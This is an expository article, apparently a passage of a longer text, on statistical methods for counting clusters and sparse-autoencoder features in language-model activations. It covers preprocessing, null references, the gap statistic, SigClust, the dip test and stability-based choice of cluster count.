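# Identifying robust features and cluster counts in neural network representations

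## Clusters and features in a network's activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers. Researchers who want to know how the network works mostly search these lists for clusters, which are groups of similar lists, and for features, which are patterns that recur across many lists and combine with one another. In both cases, they have to determine how many there are and which would appear again with fresh data or a repeated fit, an old problem in statistics. To do this, they mainly either fit the data several times and check whether the results agree, or prefer the fit with the shortest description, meaning the fewest bits needed to send the fitted model and the data encoded with its help.

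### Recording activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens available to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 768 entries, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

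To collect activations, a researcher picks a layer, runs a large body of text through the network and saves the vector at every token position. The result is a table with one row per token and one column per dimension. The methods described here use only this table for fitting, not the words themselves.

Studies vary in the layers and text they use. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded activations from GPT-2 small at layer 8, three quarters of the way through, and from GPT-4 at five sixths of its depth. They wanted a layer that would hold many features without having specialised in predicting the next token. They used 64-token stretches of text, and their largest run used 40 billion tokens. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used two layers each from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B,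 about a third and two thirds of the way through, with 100 million activations for each fit. Any count made from such a table of activations applies only to that layer and text, and it misses any feature that the text never triggers.

### Clusters

A clustering is a partition of the activations, so each activation belongs to exactly one group. *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes* (Broderick, Jordan and Pitman, 2012) gives an example in which six data points fall into the groups {1, 3, 4}, {2} and {5, 6}.

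The standard method for finding such groups is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm looks for K centres c₁, …, c_K that make the average squared distance from each of the n points to its nearest centre as small as possible:

Q(c₁, …, c_K) = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²

K-means starts from some initial centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It generally stops at a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve but that may not be the best one (von Luxburg, 2010, *Clustering stability*). Different starting centres can therefore give different clusters on the same data.

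*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, by Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, gives a one-dimensional example. In this two-interval data set, half the points are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other half evenly from 12 to 16. Most people would see two clusters. With K = 2, the best centres are 2 and 14, and the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre is 1.33, compared with 37.3 for a single centre at 8. With K = 3, the best clustering cuts one interval in half and lowers the average to 0.83. With K = 4, it cuts both and lowers the average to 0.33. The average keeps falling after K passes two because an extra centre can never make the best fit worse. The k-means objective can therefore be used to rank clusterings that have the same K, but not to choose K.

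A mixture model replaces the centres with a probability density. It treats each activation as a draw from one of K components, usually Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points):

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ)

Here πₖ is the share of activations that component k accounts for, μₖ is the component's centre, and the covariance matrix Cₖ describes its width and orientation. Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that make the recorded activations most probable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each component produced a given activation, and assigning each one to its most probable component divides the activations into clusters. Unlike k-means, the model can describe long thin clusters as easily as round ones.

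Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind to their two language models, using 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components and setting the initial centres with k-means. To keep the fits manageable, they let each component vary along only ten directions of its own, plus noise. Some components covered a single word in varying contexts, such as "National", and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. The share of narrow components grew with the total number, markedly in Gemma, but most components in Llama stayed broad even at 32,000. How broad the components are thus depends partly on the network and partly on how many components the researchers chose.

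### Learned features

Features, unlike clusters, allow an activation to belong to any number of groups, including none. In Broderick and colleagues' second example, the groups are {2, 3}, {2, 4, 6}, {3} and {3}. Point 3 belongs to three groups, point 2 to two, and points 1 and 5 to none.

In a neural network, the groups correspond to directions in activation space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the working assumption that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wⱼ is a direction and fⱼ is the amount of feature j present. There may be more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions must then overlap, but this does little harm if only a few features are present at a time.

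Neither the directions nor the amounts come with the network, so a researcher has to estimate both from the table of activations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. In its basic form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Wz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

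The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix E, and adds a second offset c. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, leaving D coefficients z, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each of the D columns of W by its coefficient and adds them up to produce the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the coefficients times a constant λ, pushes most of the coefficients to zero. Training adjusts E, W, b and c until the average loss over the table stops falling.

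Gao and colleagues used a variant called TopK. For each activation, it keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty term. The researcher can set the number of active entries directly instead of tuning λ. TopK also avoids a side effect of the penalty, which shrinks every coefficient towards zero.

Each column of W is a *learned feature*, which many papers call a "latent". An SAE has two settings, the dictionary size, D, which is the number of learned features available, and L0, which is the average number active on one activation. In the main experiment of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), D was 16,384 and L0 was 64. D corresponds to K in a clustering, and statisticians call either number the *model order*.

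Researchers choose D, just as they choose K. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports an analysis of 425,984 learned features, which is just 26 layers times 16,384 features per layer. Reconstruction error can't determine the right D, because a larger dictionary can always match the error of a smaller one. In the extreme case Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely large dictionary with a single active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly by filling the space with directions, but it would reveal nothing about the structure of the space. D can also exceed the number of learned features in use. Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million features in which only 12 million were ever active.

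A *true feature*, by contrast, is a direction that the network itself uses, if there is such a thing. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two, noting that a dictionary of 30 million entries would not establish that the network has 30 million features. They grade claims about a feature by the evidence behind them. The weakest evidence is that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activation. Stronger evidence is that the method has recovered the feature's actual direction, or that intervening on that direction changes the network's behaviour as expected. The strongest is that the account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A good SAE reconstruction alone falls below the middle of this scale.

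### Three features, eight clusters

Suppose that a network has three on-off features, which represent whether the text is in French, whether it is a quotation, and whether it is about sport. Each feature has its own direction, at right angles to the others. Any combination can occur, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible activations, which sit at the corners of a cube. K-means with K = 8 and a dictionary with D = 3 both describe these activations without error. A report of eight clusters is therefore consistent with a report of three features, because the two counts measure different things.

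The number of clusters can quickly outgrow the number of features, because m on-off features allow up to 2ᵐ clusters. Neal (2011), in *CSC 2541*, a lecture course on Bayesian methods, gives a medical example. If there are 100 diseases and a patient can have up to 10 of them, a mixture model needs about 10¹³ components to cover the combinations, while a feature description needs 100 entries.

No formula converts the number of features into the number of clusters, or the reverse. If every text has exactly one of the three features, there are three clusters. The number of clusters also depends on the features' directions. Shi and colleagues consider three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. When all three are on in equal measure, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when all are off. Three on-off features in this arrangement therefore produce seven distinct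 points rather than eight, and no method can tell from the activation which of those two cases has occurred.

The boundary between the two descriptions is also blurred in practice. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a TopK SAE as a clustering method. It deliberately keeps the dictionary small, so that the dictionary size D represents the expected number of reasoning mechanisms and k represents how many could be at work in one sentence.

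### What "robust" can mean

A robust cluster or feature is one that persists when something else changes, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies what changed. The mildest change is to the sample, where a researcher fits the same method to two random subsets of the table and measures how differently the two clusterings group the points. Agreement suggests that the groups do not depend on a few particular activations.

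Training on the same data with a different seed (the random number that sets a training run's starting weights) tests the fitting procedure. This test is important for SAEs because different starting weights can produce different dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed to estimate, for each learned feature, the chance that a close match appears in another run.

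One can also vary the number of clusters, K, and check whether a cluster found at one K is still there at twice that K. Another option is to change the fitting method. If k-means and a mixture model both find a group, it probably does not depend much on the cluster shape that either method favours. The most demanding test is to retrain the network. Two networks trained from different seeds may not use the same coordinates, so their features are usually compared by the inputs they respond to rather than by their directions.

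Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on another. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to satisfy physical equations and fitted three SAEs to each. When it paired learned features from different SAEs, the cosine similarity between their directions averaged only about 0.35, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Yet its measure of how localised causal effects are stayed stable when the network's seed changed.

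### The missing answer key

People can test a spam classifier by counting its mistakes on emails that have already been labelled. Von Luxburg names the lack of this kind of ground truth as the obvious reason why choosing a cluster count is hard. The difficulty is partly conceptual. *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* separates the question of what a desirable clustering would look like, given complete knowledge of the source of the data, from the question of how to approximate it with a limited sample. More data helps only with the second question. In the two-interval data set, the source is fully known, but the right K still depends on the purpose. Two clusters are enough to capture the gap, while keeping every point within one unit of a centre requires four.

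Human labels are only a partial substitute for an answer key. Gao and colleagues compiled 61 classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment, and for each one, checked whether a single learned feature could predict the label. They acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A network may well divide text in ways people have no words for.

Researchers have not settled what form the right answer would take. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the possibility that an SAE only imposes a new coordinate system that makes activations easier to describe. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons in one part of a language model's layers give as sparse a description as SAE features do, which weakens one reason for looking beyond neurons. Shi and colleagues review evidence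 that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which no single direction can capture. Other researchers interpret the circle as a by-product of several one-dimensional features.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two true features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Only the sum of their directions appears in the table of activations. This is a failure of identifiability, the property that only one set of parameters, up to reordering and sign, could have produced the data.

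Researchers can test a method against a known answer by choosing the directions themselves, generating artificial activations from them, and checking which directions the method finds. Gerasimov and colleagues did this alongside their work on language models. How well a method's score on this test predicts its performance on a real network depends on how closely the network's activations resemble the artificial ones.

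## Preparing the activations and testing whether they cluster at all

Before clustering a table of activations, researchers usually decide whether each row stands for a token or a whole sentence, whether to subtract the mean, whether to scale every vector to the same length, and how many dimensions to keep. These choices can change the distances between rows, and k-means uses only those distances. *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (Wycik, Tang et al., 2026) describes the same problem in biology, where different preprocessing can produce different groups from the same data. Even a well-prepared table may contain no clusters, so researchers should test for cluster structure before estimating the number of clusters.

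### Tokens or sentences

To group sentences or documents rather than tokens, a researcher has to turn many token vectors into one. The usual options are to average them or to take a single vector that the network uses as a summary. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the two in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for the averaged token vectors.

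The choice of input text can also change the number of clusters. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) clustered 2,168 invoices with k-means, choosing K by the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Activations from the language model DeBERTa produced 52 clusters when the text gave only the vendor, date and price, but two when it also listed the items bought. When DeBERTa's summary token represented each invoice, those two clusters merely separated long vectors from short ones. SBERT, a model trained to represent whole sentences, produced 54 clusters without the items and 59 with them.

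### A few enormous coordinates

Vector length causes problems in most language models because a few tokens have some coordinates far larger than all the others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values up to 100,000 times the typical size. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appear in two coordinates, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly constant whatever the text, and the network depends on them as a kind of built-in offset.

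These tokens stand out because of their position rather than their meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary item of seven models in the first position, and over 98% developed the large values. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 processing blocks, the large values appear at block 4 and vanish at block 62, so almost any layer a researcher records will contain them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the large values to a single coordinate, which triggers them once it passes a certain level.

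*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of the first token's vector rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. It also proves that, in the table for one text, the sum of squares along the strongest direction is at least M + αR, where M is the squared length of the first vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the rest, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the rest line up with the first. If a 500-token text has a first vector of length 1,000 and all its other vectors have length 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 499, so one direction holds at least 99.95% of the total. K-means with K = 2 would put the first tokens of all texts in one cluster and everything else in the other.

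Averaging the token vectors in a sentence carries the first token's very large vector into the result. If that vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, it adds a vector of length 50 to the average of a 20-token sentence and one of length 20 to the average of a 50-token sentence. The other tokens together add at most 1. Clustering these averages would therefore largely group sentences by length.

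The simplest remedy is to delete the affected rows from the table, which does not change the network. Scaling every vector to unit length is not enough, because the affected tokens would still form a tight clump. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that after the large values appear, these tokens have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another.

### Centring and scaling

The activations of ordinary tokens also crowd into a narrow cone, which researchers call *anisotropy*. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random activations across 21 language models. By comparison, about 95% of pairs of random directions in a 768-dimensional space have a cosine similarity between −0.07 and 0.07. If every activation is a shared vector plus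 an independent deviation, an average similarity of 0.95 means that the shared vector accounts for about 95% of the squared length.

Subtracting the mean removes the shared vector. This doesn't affect k-means by itself, because the distances between rows stay the same, but it matters a lot for any method that compares angles. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that in three code models, uncorrected cosine similarities would mostly reflect one shared direction rather than relations between programming languages.

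Centring leaves the coordinates on different scales. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) split the cosine similarity into one contribution per coordinate and found that a few "rogue dimensions" supplied most of it. The paper corrected for this by standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six recent models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model, so preprocessing that suits one model may not suit another.

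Centring activations and scaling them to unit length can create false clusters. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, most centred activations lie well to one side of the mean or the other, and scaling moves them close to two opposite points. A single bell-shaped cloud then becomes two tight clusters.

Equalising the variance can instead hide clusters. Take two equally large clouds whose centres are 10 apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The variance along the axis joining the centres is 26. Rescaling that axis to unit variance shrinks the separation to about 2, while the standard deviation on every other axis stays at 1. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) argues more generally that a strictly isotropic space, one that uses all directions equally, cannot contain clusters.

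### Reducing the number of dimensions

In high dimensions, the distances between points become more similar relative to their size. Two points from a round Gaussian cloud with unit variance are typically 1.8 apart in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 768 dimensions they are typically 39.2 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. If a second such cloud is centred five units away, a plot along the line through the two centres would show two clear groups. Yet points in different clouds are typically 39.5 apart, less than 1% farther than points in the same cloud. The effect is weaker in real activations because their variance is spread unevenly across dimensions. In Ceccherini and colleagues' SBERT data, 61 of the 384 dimensions held 80% of the variance.

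Many researchers therefore reduce the data by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of variance and keeps the first few. The directions with the most variance may not be the ones that separate the groups. Holmström and colleagues tested a method that keeps enough components to explain 98% of the variance. In several models, including Qwen3-8B, two components were enough at the layers where the method reported the most sharing between languages. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of ten languages a text was in. At these layers, it did no better than chance on the components the method kept, but reached 96–99% accuracy on those it discarded. Clustering the two components would therefore have missed the languages. A cluster count based on PCA should be reported with the number of components kept and a check on how the count changes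 when the top few are removed.

### Tokens from the same document

A table with a million rows may hold far fewer than a million independent observations, because tokens from one document share a topic and style, and each activation carries information from earlier tokens. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the 500 preceding activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Part of that is expected by chance, since 500 random directions would capture a quarter of the variance in a 2,000-dimensional space.

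Survey statisticians have a rough correction for grouped samples, called the design effect. If n tokens come from documents of m tokens each, and r is the correlation between two tokens of the same document, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent tokens. For a million tokens in documents of 500, with r = 0.05, this gives 1,000,000 / 25.95, or about 38,500. Longer documents would barely help. These 2,000 documents can never be worth more than 2,000 / 0.05 = 40,000 independent tokens, however long they are.

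Strictly, the formula applies to the average of a single quantity, and r varies between quantities. It may be close to zero for a property of individual words, but it is close to 1 for the language of the document, in which case the million tokens are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones.

Subsamples should consist of whole documents. If a researcher splits tokens at random, nearly every document contributes to both halves, and the halves agree partly because they share documents. The halves should also have a similar mix of token positions, because Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary along more dimensions later in a text.

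### Null references

K-means returns K groups from practically any set of points. With K = 2, it splits a one-dimensional bell curve down the middle and reduces the sum of squares by 64%, even though there is only one group. To judge such a figure, researchers need a null reference, data that resembles the real activations but lacks the structure in question. They prepare and cluster both datasets in the same way and compare the results.

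| Null reference | What it preserves | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled columns: each coordinate's values shuffled among the rows | The distribution of each coordinate | Groups that come from single coordinates, such as one with a few enormous values |
| A Gaussian with the same covariance | The mean, the spread and all correlations | Groups that k-means has cut from one elongated cloud |
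| Activations of an untrained network on the same text | The words, their positions and the architecture | Groups that exist before training, such as repeats of one word |

Shuffling the values within each column is a weak test for clusters because it counts any correlation between coordinates as structure, so a single tilted ellipse would pass. It can also miss real clusters, because shuffling preserves the gap between two groups that differ in only one coordinate. Rotating the data to its principal components before shuffling prevents the tilted ellipse from passing, since the shuffled data then keeps the original covariance.

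The Gaussian reference can also suggest clusters where there are none, because a single skewed or heavy-tailed group already differs from a Gaussian. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, instead estimate a smooth, single-peaked density from the data and draw the reference samples from it.

Comparison with an untrained network, which researchers also use to test learned features, shows only whether training produced a cluster. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the enormous activation values on the first token emerge around step 1,000 of training in the Pythia models, so a cluster of first tokens would also pass this test.

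Scrambled and Gaussian reference tables have independent rows, whereas in the real table, tokens from the same document form a small clump. Keeping one token per document removes this difference but makes the table much smaller.

### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, turned the comparison with a null reference into a rule for choosing K. Let W_K be the within-cluster sum of squares. The gap statistic compares its logarithm with the average over simulated reference data sets:

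Gap(K) = E*[log W_K] − log W_K

The reference points are usually drawn uniformly at random from a box around the data. The gap statistic rule picks the smallest K for which Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K + 1) − s, where s allows for the simulation error in Gap(K + 1). Unlike the silhouette score, which is undefined for a single cluster, this rule can return K = 1. It does so when adding a second centre improves the fit to the real data no more than it improves the fit to the reference data.

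The two-interval data set illustrates the rule. The reference spreads points evenly over the data's full range, from 0 to 16. The average squared distances below are W_K divided by the number of points, and this division cancels out in the gap.

| K | Data | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.33 | 21.33 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.37 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.39 |

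The gap rises sharply from one cluster to two and then falls, so the rule returns two. At four clusters, the gap rises again to exactly its value at two, so choosing the highest gap would produce a tie.

The orientation of the reference box can change the estimated number of clusters. For example, if the data form one long, thin Gaussian cloud along the diagonal of a square, adding a second centre cuts the cloud's sum of squares by 64%, but cuts that of a filled square by only 37.5%. The gap therefore rises, and the rule returns at least two clusters. If the box is rotated to align with the cloud, a second centre cuts the reference sum of squares by 75%, and the rule returns one cluster. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* gives the rotated box as the default. The software also sums unsquared distances by default, whereas the 2001 method squares them.

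The gap statistic can give a misleading count for a continuous curve, even with a rotated box. When K-means cuts a curve into K pieces, the average squared distance falls roughly as 1/K², but in a filled two-dimensional box it falls only as 1/K. For points spread evenly around a circle, the gap therefore tends to keep rising with K, and the count may depend mainly on the largest K tried. Very heavy tails can also inflate the count, because each new centre captures a few more distant points. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites earlier findings that the statistic tends to overestimate K and can fail when clusters differ in density. Wycik and colleagues cite a dramatic overestimate on cancer gene-expression data.

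### SigClust and the dip test

SigClust tests whether the best split of the data into two clusters could have come from a single Gaussian. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) describes the procedure. The researcher runs k-means with K = 2 and computes the cluster index, which is the within-cluster sum of squares divided by the total. The researcher then fits one Gaussian to the data, simulates perhaps 1,000 data sets from it and computes the index for each. The p-value is the share of simulated indices below the real one.

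In one dimension, a Gaussian has an index of about 0.36. The two-interval data set scores 0.036, far too low for a single Gaussian. But with enough points, SigClust also rejects the Gaussian for one interval of evenly spread points with no gap, which scores 0.25, and for a circle, which scores 0.59 compared with 0.68 for a round two-dimensional Gaussian. Rejection means only that the data are not Gaussian, which *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) gives as the test's alternative hypothesis. With millions of activations, some departure from a Gaussian is almost certain, so the size of the difference in the index is more informative than the p-value.

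Heavy tails can make SigClust either more or less likely to reject. The double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian, has a cluster index of 0.50, too high for the test to reject. A few vectors as long as those of the first tokens lower the index almost to zero, and the test rejects decisively. For less extreme outliers, *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows the standard version of the test failing to confirm a split between the outliers and the rest of the data.

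The dip test (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, without assuming a Gaussian. It measures the dip, which is the largest vertical distance between the data's cumulative distribution and the closest single-peaked one, and compares it with the dips of same-sized samples drawn from a uniform distribution. The largest possible dip is 1/4, for two equal groups with no spread within either group. The two-interval data set has a dip of 1/6.

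A heavy-tailed cloud with one peak correctly passes the dip test as a single group. But small groups are hard to detect, because a group with a share p of the points can raise the dip to at most p/2. First tokens in 500-token texts make up 1/500 of the points, so they can raise it to at most 0.001.

The test also works only on one-dimensional data, so the researcher must project the activations onto a line. The line between two k-means centres is a natural choice, but fitting k-means tends to make the centres look far apart, so it is safer to find the line with one set of documents and test it on another. Even then, data that lie on a curve may give a false sign of clusters. Points spread evenly around a circle pile up at both ends when projected onto any line in the circle's plane, which gives two peaks without any clusters.

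### Points that belong to no cluster

Density methods such as DBSCAN can leave some points out of every cluster. DBSCAN finds points with at least a set number of neighbours within a set radius, links those that are close together, and labels isolated points as noise. It treats an evenly filled circle as one cluster, and a heavy-tailed cloud as a dense core surrounded by noise. The share of noise is worth reporting next to any cluster count, because when it is large the count describes only a minority of the data. One published study of a language model left 77.1% of points unassigned.

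The share depends heavily on the settings when distances are nearly equal. Among 1,000 points from the round 768-dimensional cloud described earlier, a point has on average less than one neighbour within a distance of 36, but nearly all the other points lie within 42, so a modest change in the radius can turn a table that is all noise into a single cluster. Running the method with the same settings on a Gaussian reference shows how much noise to expect from a cloud with no clusters.

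## Choosing a cluster count by agreement across subsamples

A researcher who finds signs of cluster structure in a table of activations still has to choose the number of clusters, K. One approach is to cluster random subsamples of the table separately and check whether the same clusters appear in each. K-means should find nearly the same groups each time if K is suitable, but if K is too large, it has to split a real group, and chance differences between the samples may determine which one. The *instability* at K is the expected distance between clusterings fitted to two samples from the same source, and the simplest rule chooses the K with the lowest instability.

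### The procedure

Von Luxburg describes a scheme that most versions share:

1. Make several altered copies of the data, usually by drawing random subsamples.
2. Cluster every copy for each K from 2 up to some maximum.
3. For each K, measure the distance between every pair of clusterings.
4. Average these distances to estimate the instability at K.
5. Divide the average by a baseline, because instability tends to grow with K even in data without clusters.
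6. Choose the K with the lowest result.

The search starts at two because a single cluster is always perfectly stable. The basic procedure therefore cannot report that there are no clusters.

Instead of subsampling, researchers can add noise to the points, project them onto random directions, or simulate new data from a fitted model. Too large a change destroys the groups, while too small a change produces the same clusters in every copy, whatever K is. There is no general formula for the right amount of change.

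Two subsamples usually contain different points, so a researcher needs a common set of points to compare their clusterings. The researcher can either use only the points in both subsamples or extend each clustering to the points in the other subsample. K-means clusterings are extended by assigning each new point to its nearest centre.

### Measuring the distance between two clusterings

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next. Pair counting avoids this problem by considering only which pairs of points share a cluster. Let N be the number of pairs, a the number that share a cluster in the first clustering, b the number that do so in the second, and s the number that do so in both. The pair-counting distance is the share of pairs on which the clusterings disagree:

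d = (a + b − 2s) / N

One minus this distance is the Rand index. When K is large, nearly all pairs are apart in both clusterings, so the distance is small even if the clusterings are unrelated. Two random clusterings into 100 equal groups disagree on only about 2% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this by subtracting ab/N, the number of shared pairs expected by chance:

ARI = (s − ab/N) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/N)

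It equals 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random labels.

The minimal matching distance counts points instead of pairs. It renumbers the clusters of B to match those of A as well as possible, then takes the share of the n points whose labels still differ:

d = min over π of (1/n) × (number of points i with A(i) ≠ π(B(i)))

Here π ranges over all ways of renumbering the clusters.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures agreement in bits. The entropy H(A) is the average number of bits needed to state which cluster of A a point belongs to. The mutual information I is the number of those bits that knowing the point's cluster in B would save. With E as the mutual information expected for random labels, a common version is

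AMI = (I − E) / ((H(A) + H(B))/2 − E)

### Two clusters or three

In the two-interval data set, the points lie from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. If the samples are very large and k-means always finds the best centres, then with K = 2 the boundary between the clusters lies in the empty gap. No point ever changes cluster, so the instability is 0.

With K = 3, the extra centre must split one of the intervals. Centres at 2, 13 and 15 fit exactly as well as centres at 1, 3 and 14, so chance differences between samples determine which solution is chosen. If two clusterings split different intervals, they disagree on every pair that either cut separates. A random pair lies on opposite sides of the cut in the left interval with probability 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the probability is the same for the right. The pair-counting distance is therefore 1/4. Two independent samples split different intervals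 half the time, so the instability is 1/8.

We normalise this value by dividing it by the disagreement between randomly shuffled labels. The three clusters hold 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the points, so two random points share a cluster with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8. Two shuffled clusterings therefore disagree on a pair with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.469. The normalised disagreement is 0.125 / 0.469, or about 0.27, and the rule picks two clusters rather than three.

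The other measures lead to the same choice:

| Measure at K = 3 | Same interval split | Different intervals split | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-counting distance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Minimal matching distance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

One minus the average ARI is 0.27, the same as the normalised pair-counting distance, because the ARI already corrects for random labels. A clustering can have low instability even when K is the wrong number of clusters.

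### Comparing overlapping subsamples

Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon (2002), in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, drew 100 pairs of overlapping subsamples for each cluster count K and compared the two clusterings in each pair on the points they shared. They looked at the whole distribution of similarities rather than the average, and chose the last K before the distribution changed from a narrow peak near 1 to a wide spread.

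Their first example, a mixture of four Gaussian clouds, shows why they did not just choose the most stable K. With K = 2, nearly every run separated the two upper clouds from the two lower ones, so two clusters were at least as stable as four. The similarities stayed close to 1 up to K = 4 and spread out at K = 5, so the rule returned four. For points spread evenly through a cube, the similarities were widely spread at every K, which is the method's sign that there are no clusters.

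Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, pointed out that this rule can overestimate the number of clusters when there are many. If there are k real clusters and the algorithm looks for k + 1, it splits one of them and leaves the others intact, so the similarity is about (k − 1)/k. With ten clusters that is 0.9, and with 1,000 it is 0.999. Any measure that averages over the whole table has this weakness, which matters for language models because researchers often fit thousands of clusters to their activations.

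### Predicting one half from the other

In *Stability-Based Model Selection*, Lange, Braun and colleagues (2002) avoided shared points by splitting the data into two disjoint halves. They clustered each half and trained a classifier on the first to predict a point's cluster. They then applied the classifier to the second half and compared its predictions with the clusters found there, using the minimal matching distance. Their 2004 follow-up, *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions*, interprets the resulting score as a classification risk to be minimised over K.

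The classifier should draw the same kind of boundary as the clustering method. The natural classifier for k-means assigns each point to the nearest centre. A poor match adds disagreement, so it can make good clusters look unstable but can't make bad ones look stable. Lange and colleagues tested this on three concentric rings. With a clustering method that follows chains of neighbouring points and a matching classifier, their procedure found all three rings. Two competing procedures failed because their classifiers could draw only straight boundaries.

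Prediction strength, the method of Tibshirani and Walther, also clusters a training half and a test half, but it scores the worst cluster instead of the average. For each test cluster, it takes the share of pairs that the training centres also place together:

ps(K) = the smallest of these K shares

The researcher repeats this over several random splits, averages the results, and chooses the largest K with a prediction strength above a threshold of 0.8 to 0.9. In the two-interval data set, ps(2) is 1. With K = 3, the strength is 1 if both halves of the data lead to the same split. Otherwise, the training centres cut one of the test clusters in half and keep only half of its pairs together, so the strength is 1/2. The average is 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the researcher rejects K = 3.

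Tibshirani and Walther proved that prediction strength can identify the right count for evenly filled balls of equal size whose centres are at least two diameters apart. As the sample grows, the strength approaches 1 at the true number of clusters and is at most 2/3 at any larger number. The proof requires at least two dimensions because it assumes that the two halves of the data cut the same ball in unrelated directions. However, both halves tend to cut a long, thin cluster in the same place. In a simulation with two such clusters, the k-means version chose the right count in only 27 of 50 runs and chose four clusters in 19.

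The method did better on round clusters. It found the correct number of clusters in all 50 runs with three clusters in 1,000 dimensions, while the gap statistic did so in eight. When four clusters overlapped heavily, the method was right only once and usually returned one cluster.

### Scores for pairs and for single clusters

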